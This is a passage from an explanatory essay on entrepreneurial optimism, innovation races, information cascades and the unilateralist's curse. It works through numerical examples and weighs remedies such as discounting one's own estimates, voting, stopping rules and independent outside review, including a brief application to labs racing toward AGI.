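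Entrepreneurs in the model also care how their finds rank against other people's. Without that concern, the arithmetic is simple. Let c be the yearly cost of searching, μ the yearly improvement an entrepreneur expects, and σ the standard deviation of the project's random changes over a year. She stops when the project has fallen below its best by

d = (σ² / 2μ) × ln(c / (c − μ)).

For a realist, who expects no improvement, d is σ²/(2c). The average find is worth d, and the average search takes d²/σ² years. Here are three entrepreneurs who each pay $1 million a year, with σ at about $4.5 million:

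| Yearly improvement she expects | Stops after a fall of | Average find | Average search | Average gain after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10 million | $10 million | 5 years | $5 million |
| $0.6 million | $15.3 million | $15.3 million | 11.7 years | $3.6 million |
| $0.8 million | $20 million | $20 million | 20 years | Nothing |

The strongest optimist finds something twice as good as the realist does but takes four times as long, and the cost of the longer search cancels the whole gain. Howes and colleagues count the finds as output without subtracting search costs, so higher output in their model doesn't mean the entrepreneurs are better off.

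The argument that society gains therefore depends on benefits to other people. If a find is worth twice as much to society as to its finder, society gets $15 million after costs from the realist and $20 million from the strongest optimist. The optimist does more good than the realist whenever a find is worth more than one and a half times as much to society as to its finder.

Optimism also spreads the results further apart, as Howes and colleagues prove for the full model. In the example, the typical find is about $7 million higher for the strongest optimists than for the realists, and the 90th-percentile find is $23 million higher.

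Their entrepreneurs always get something from the search, whereas a racer pursuing an impossible goal gets nothing. In the five-candidate race, Ana's persistence raised the chance of reaching a feasible goal from 74% to 93%. If the goal has a 30% chance of being feasible, which is the candidates' average estimate, her persistence costs $4.7 million on average and raises the overall chance of success by 5.6 percentage points. That is worthwhile for society only if the invention is worth at least $84 million, $34 million more than the prize.

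Howes and colleagues also found that countries with a larger share of entrepreneurs tend to be more unequal, with a correlation of about 0.57 across 46 countries. The share of people who say they have the ability to start a business accounts for 31% of the variation in entrepreneurship across 50 countries. Fear of failure accounts for 0.1%, and willingness to take risks accounts for 0.4% across 33 countries. This supports the idea that entrepreneurs differ from other people more in their beliefs than in their taste for risk.

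But the comparison is a weak test of the model. People may feel able to start a business because many of their neighbours have done it, and they may be right. The data don't show whether optimists quit later or find better things. The inequality measures also depend only on the ratios between incomes, so they would not change if every entrepreneur's find doubled in value, as in the simple version above. These measures may reflect how many entrepreneurs a country has, whatever those entrepreneurs believe.

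*Overconfident entrepreneurs* provides more direct evidence, though its results are preliminary. It reports that overconfident entrepreneurs added economic value on balance, because they invested more in innovation and produced more of it. They were also more likely to borrow from informal lenders, who typically charge much more.

### What the herd can learn from an optimist

Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people are useful because they don't follow the crowd. Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt an invention. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. If the first two turn the invention down, a sensible third person will too, even if her own signal favors it. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone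 after her is in the same position.

Economists call this an information cascade. A formula in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) implies that the crowd in this example settles on the right choice only 75% of the time, even though its members could be almost certain of the answer if they shared their signals.

Now suppose that the second person slightly overrates her own signal. When it conflicts with the first person's choice, a realist might follow either one, but she always follows her signal. Others can therefore infer her signal from her choice, and the crowd is now right 81% of the time. She is no more likely to be wrong than the realist, so her slight overconfidence harms nobody.

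Greater overconfidence does have a drawback. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) explains that Bernardo and Welch distinguish "modest" overconfidence, in which people still give some weight to earlier choices, from "extreme" overconfidence, in which they use only their own signal. Suppose two people with bad signals have declined, and an extremely overconfident third person has a good one. She goes ahead, although the invention has only a 30% chance of being good, but her choice lets a fourth person with a good signal know that the evidence is evenly balanced. Bernardo and Welch conclude that the best share of overconfident people depends on how overconfident they are, how accurate everyone's signals are and how large the group is.

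This argument works only for optimists who act on evidence. If Ana would have joined the race whatever her private tests had shown, others learn nothing about the goal from her joining. Her results might still help them, but racers often keep their results secret.

### Who pays for the race?

Racers waste money when they repeat one another's work. If four laboratories each build the same $5 million test rig, three of the rigs may add very little. Racers may also spend far more on being first than society gains from it, because the winner takes the whole prize even if a rival would have succeeded soon afterwards. Suppose an invention is worth $5 million a year and permanent rights to it are worth $50 million. A winner who beats a rival by six months gives society $2.5 million of extra use but collects $50 million.

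Optimists make this worse, since several of them can each expect to win. Even unbiased firms can waste money this way. Awaya and Krishna showed that such firms can start projects that a planner who knew both firms' signals would never have started. But these losses fall mainly on the racers and their investors, who chose to take the risk.

A larger loss is possible when success harms people outside the race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can do something that affects everybody. If the act is harmful, and each of n people independently has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does it is

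1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is 10%, the chance is 41% for five people and 65% for ten. This can happen even if none of them is selfish or biased. The group's average opinion may be quite accurate, but the most favourable opinion determines what happens.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking that they "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

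Another is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He told nobody at first, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was building a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. It isn't clear that the world would have been better off if he had kept quiet, but he spoke up for much the same reason as founders who join a race because they fear their rivals.

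A race for a large prize has problems that the basic calculation leaves out. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that if people are biased toward optimism, even a single person may go ahead with something very harmful. Self-interested people may also do things they know are bad for everyone else.

### Would rational people avoid the curse?

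The calculation assumes that everyone acts on their own impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that rational people wouldn't do this. Your decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably had doubts, so you should be more doubtful too.

But if everyone reasoned this way and never acted, you could learn nothing about their impressions from their inaction, and you might as well follow your own. In the balance the post describes, people with a favourable impression act only some of the time. With 15 people whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, someone with a favourable impression should act with about 15% probability.

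If the act is as likely to be good as harmful, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the results for these 15 people are:

| How they decide | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each follows their own impression | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |
| Everyone must agree | Almost never | 99% |

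Careful reasoning helps, but a vote helps far more because it uses everyone's evidence. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic person then decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg count this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, and suggest that some UN Security Council vetoes may be examples.

### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already deal with many such cases. Suppose a researcher finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. She should usually pass it on for further testing, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Likewise, a market needs people to try ideas that most others think worthless. An entrepreneur may be wise to remember that she will probably fail, but it can still be good for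 society that she tries.

Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, badly regulated activities and new technologies. His example is leaded petrol, which came into use in the 1920s, when governments were poorly equipped to control pollution. He also argues that a large technology company should be more careful than a small one, because it can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and governments may find a popular product hard to restrict even if it harms others. He thought future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would combine all three dangers.

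Hornbein (2020) goes further in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, arguing that the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks in most areas. People already have strong reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and punishment for dissent, so a general rule against acting alone would slow progress. Hornbein makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but says the dangers there are already widely understood.

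His historical examples are less convincing than they look. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people who did not share their aims, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is famous for dismissing a warning of an American missile attack as a false alarm, so his example supports holding back. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits the argument better.

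Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries opposed them. They suggest that we may remember successes better than failures, or that past societies were so conformist that they needed more people to act alone. They also consider that centuries of success may amount to a single lucky bet, if the benefits of different inventions depend on the same underlying facts. The historical record also has a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

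### When should optimists be free to race?

History is therefore a poor guide to new dangers, but it gives good reason to leave optimists alone when only they bear the losses if they fail and their success does little harm. If Ana spends her savings trying to develop a better battery, other people lose almost nothing if she fails and get better batteries if she succeeds.

The answer also depends on whether anyone can undo a harmful success. Suppose the 15 people in the table are considering a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product is worth $100 million to society, and a bad one costs $10 million before the government withdraws it. Deciding by vote, instead of letting any one of them act alone, leaves society only about $4 million better off on average, and a long delay could easily cost more than that. If a bad product instead does $1 billion of permanent damage,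 the average gain from voting rises to about $480 million.

Finally, the curse depends on whether people's mistakes are independent. If all five people in the earlier example rely on the same study, they all make the same mistake when it is misleading, so the chance that somebody acts falls from 41% to 10%. But a majority vote would also be wrong 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their mistakes were independent. Shared mistakes therefore weaken the curse but make it harder to correct by asking more people.

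In the race to AGI, optimism about feasibility and optimism about safety have very different consequences. If AGI is out of reach, investors and lenders will bear most of the loss, though a large enough loss could spread through the economy. If AGI is feasible but the racers are wrong about safety, everyone could suffer, and the harm might be permanent. The laboratories will probably make some of the same mistakes, since they use similar methods and hire one another's staff.

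### Remedies, and what they cost if the optimists are right

The easiest remedy is for people to discount their own estimates of an act's value because they are the ones who want to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calculates by how much. Suppose four people can act, and both the true values of acts and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of one unit. Each person should act only if their estimate is above about one unit, instead of above zero. This cuts the chance that somebody acts from 50% to 9% when the act's true value is minus one, but only from almost 100% to 94% when it is plus one.

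Discounting one's estimate does more harm if nobody else could have acted. A lone inventor who mistakenly thinks that three other people are considering the same idea will go ahead with the good act only 50% of the time, compared with 84% if she trusts her estimate. Selection is also a problem, because the people who discount their estimates drop out and those who never thought of doing so stay. If three of the five people in the first example hold back, the chance of harm falls from 41% to 19%, but the decision is left to the two least cautious.

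A group could pool its forecasts before anyone decides. If all five candidates in the basic race adopted their average belief, they would spend much less on an impossible goal but would also be less likely to reach a feasible one. If Ana was optimistic because she had better evidence, averaging would dilute it. Explaining the evidence would be better, but she may not want her rivals to have it, and in some fields publishing it would be dangerous.

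Pooling only the racers' forecasts leaves out the doubters, and voting can do the same. Suppose 25 teams could have developed a dangerous technology, 20 decided against it, and the other five now vote on whether to use it. The five may well approve something that most of the 25 would have rejected. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg raise this objection to limiting the vote to those able to act, and also suggest that everyone affected might deserve a vote. But outsiders may lack important information, and including them slows the decision.

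Deferring to a group doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines under which the work could proceed. The pause delayed the optimists by several months.

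The loss is much greater when the group is wrong and never changes its mind. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. If the officials with access to them had voted on whether to leak them, he would probably have lost. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that a habit of deferring to the group can strengthen powerful groups, such as mafia bosses who keep a cartel together.

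Racers who worry about wasting money can decide in advance when to stop. The International Coaching Federation's *Overconfidence can Lead Entrepreneurs to Succeed…or Fail* describes a simulation by the researcher Elfenbein. In it, founders who started readily but quit quickly did almost as well as founders who calculated the odds perfectly at every moment. A stopping rule lets optimists try unlikely ideas while limiting their losses.

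However, a time limit removes the benefit of refusing to quit, which Howes and colleagues attribute to optimism. If Ana raced alone, a five-year limit would save up to $8 million on an impossible goal, but would cut her chance of reaching a feasible one from 93% to 63%. A time limit also does little to protect outsiders from a dangerous success, which could come in the first year. Protecting them requires a different rule, such as stopping if a test reveals a particular danger, and someone other than the racer to check the result.

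Outside review is the most promising remedy for harm to others, because it doesn't rely on the optimists to doubt themselves. If a panel blocks 80% of harmful projects, it would cut the 41% chance of harm in the first example to about 8%. If it also blocks 20% of good projects, society loses a fifth of what the optimists would have achieved. Review may also delay the projects it approves. If a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay means 5,000 people die whom it would have saved.

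The reviewers must also be independent. Armstrong complains that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them relied partly on reviewers with similar priorities. People who have spent their careers in a field are often optimistic about it, so a panel drawn only from them could repeat the racers' mistakes. A panel should include qualified people who considered the work and decided not to do it.
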